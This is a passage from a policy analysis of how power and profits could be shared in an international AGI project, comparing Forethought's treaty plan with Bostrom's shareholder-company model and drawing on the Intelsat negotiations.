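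Separate systems also conflict with the reason for having a joint project. Each one would give a country some of the people, data and computing power it needed to start a rival project, which could bring back the race that Forethought wants to avoid. Reserved domains would carry less of this risk because the partners would still share a single model. But somebody would have to set the boundaries between domains, and under Forethought's voting rules that could easily be the US.

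### Shares in the profits

Equity could suit a declining partner because it can provide an income even when the project no longer needs that partner's chips or engineers. If the AGI project made a profit of $1 trillion a year and paid out all of it, the US would get $520 billion and the other eight founders would get $150 billion between them.

Countries in good standing would share $100 billion, half divided equally and half by population. If there were 190 such countries with a combined population of 8 billion, a country of 10 million would receive about $326 million a year, or $33 per person. The American share would be about $1,500 per person.

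The founders would have to invest in the same proportions. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. The eight smaller founders would together owe $150 billion of that, which is a lot to pay for such limited control.

The partners might not receive the profits promptly either. The treaty does not list the choice between paying out and reinvesting profits as a major decision, so the US could lawfully keep the money inside the project for years while its partners grew weaker.

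Bostrom proposes developing AGI through one or more companies instead of a treaty organisation. People, pension funds and governments worldwide, including those of rival states, could buy shares in them. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. Bostrom notes that several leading AI developers and chip companies already have publicly traded shares, so this would be a smaller change than creating an international project.

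A partner could have a large income from the company and almost no say in what it did if its shares carried few votes. In Bostrom's example, some shares carry one vote, others ten and others a thousand. If outside investors held 90 percent of the shares with one vote each, and a founding group held the other 10 percent with a thousand votes each, the founders would have 99 percent of the votes. Bostrom's numbers are only illustrative, and he would prefer to spread the votes widely.

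The main protection in Bostrom's model comes from shareholders' interests. If influential Americans owned shares, they would have good reason to oppose a government seizure that hurt them along with foreign investors. South Africa's property clause may have lasted for a similar reason. Forethought's later plan could gain some of this protection, since companies and individuals could buy some of the 23 percent.

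Bostrom also argues that existing company law would be quicker to use than a new treaty, and perhaps more reliable. Private investors could fund the project instead of governments. Bostrom puts the inequality of world share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92, on a scale from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (complete inequality). A project owned only by Americans would be even more unequal, scoring about 0.96 even if every American had an equal share.

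However, a foreign shareholder would still depend on the host government. The US could raise taxes on the company or take it over. It could also stop the company from selling its best AI abroad, even while foreign shareholders kept receiving dividends. Bostrom recognises that the US would be more tempted to seize the company if it made enormous profits or became militarily important. He also accepts that other countries might prefer a treaty, because the US would collect most of the company's taxes and an agreement among governments might seem more legitimate.

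Forethought makes the more basic objection that company law was not designed to control political power. It also expects that a government would eventually step in to control a private AGI project, probably in a hurry and without involving its allies.

This disagreement is partly about whether a powerful government would find it harder to break a treaty or to violate property rights. Zimbabwe's land seizures and the end of wartime atomic cooperation show that neither treaties nor property rights are very reliable once a government stops needing the other side. Bostrom suggests combining the two through a treaty that confirms the shareholders' rights. Shares also have the advantage that their owners can sell them. A declining partner that lost confidence in the US could sell its shares while the price was still high, but it would have no obvious way to sell a seat among the founders.

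### Should there be only one project?

Some objections apply to any single project, however its members share power. *Should there be just one western AGI project* warns that centralising the work could reduce innovation. Centralisation might also provoke China to try to slow the US down, for instance by blockading Taiwan, or to try harder to steal the model weights. If American leaders had justified the project as a way to beat China, they might find it politically difficult to pause even with a comfortable lead.

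Forethought expects a monopoly to make pausing easier, because no close competitor would be ready to overtake it. Both effects are plausible, and whether political leaders believed in the lead might matter more than its size.

These arguments overlook another risk of a monopoly. A declining partner that lost access to the only system would have no alternative, whereas it could turn to another if several companies or countries offered similar AI. Bostrom's model could work with either one company or several, and he does not say which would be better.

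Forethought presents its plan with little confidence. It worries that an international project could be slow and bureaucratic or could concentrate too much power. The plan's author became more doubtful about such projects after first writing it, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI safe.

### Renegotiating after AGI

The treaty would be temporary, with a deadline for definitive terms that could fall five years after AGI. This may be the term that most worries a declining partner. Forethought argues that nobody yet knows how to govern a world with AGI, and that people will do it better after more thought and with AGI's help. A permanent treaty written now could lock in serious mistakes.

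A temporary treaty is also easier to sign, because it can leave some of the hardest questions for later. By doing this, Intelsat's founders reached their interim agreements in 1964, only two years after the US committed itself to a global satellite system.

The allies accepted a weak position in 1964 because everyone expected American dominance in satellites to fade. They expected to bargain again later from a stronger position, while the US tried to make the interim period last as long as possible. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share of votes at 40 percent and moved management of the system from an American company to Intelsat itself.

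With AGI, power could instead shift toward the US. Forethought acknowledges that the US may be less willing to trade away later influence if it expects its dominance to grow. This considerably weakens the case for the clause, because Intelsat's interim deal attracted the allies by promising them better terms later.

The US could also influence when the five years began. Under the draft treaty, an expert committee would decide, if necessary, whether AGI had arrived. Appointing that committee is not on the list of major decisions, so the US might be able to choose its members.

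The consequences of missing the deadline matter even more, but the draft doesn't specify any. If the interim rules continued, the US would keep its majority and would be under little pressure to agree. If they lapsed, the smaller partners would lose their votes and their legal right to use the shutdown switches, while the US would still have half of the computing power on its territory. In both cases, the US would have less to fear from failed talks than its partners.

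The smaller founders could demand a fallback before they signed. For example, the treaty could automatically reduce the American share of votes to 40 percent, Intelsat's eventual cap, if the members missed the deadline. South Africa's negotiators similarly settled the main principles of the permanent constitution before their temporary protections expired. Forethought advises the other democracies to form a coalition before they approach the US, as the Europeans did in the Intelsat talks, and that coalition could sensibly ask for a fallback.

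The US could still ignore a written fallback, so the partners would need a way to penalize it for doing so, which split custody could provide. If unlocking each new model required six founders to agree, any four could refuse until the US accepted the new terms. They could do this even if nobody still needed their chips or engineers, but only while the US could not train an equally good model without them.
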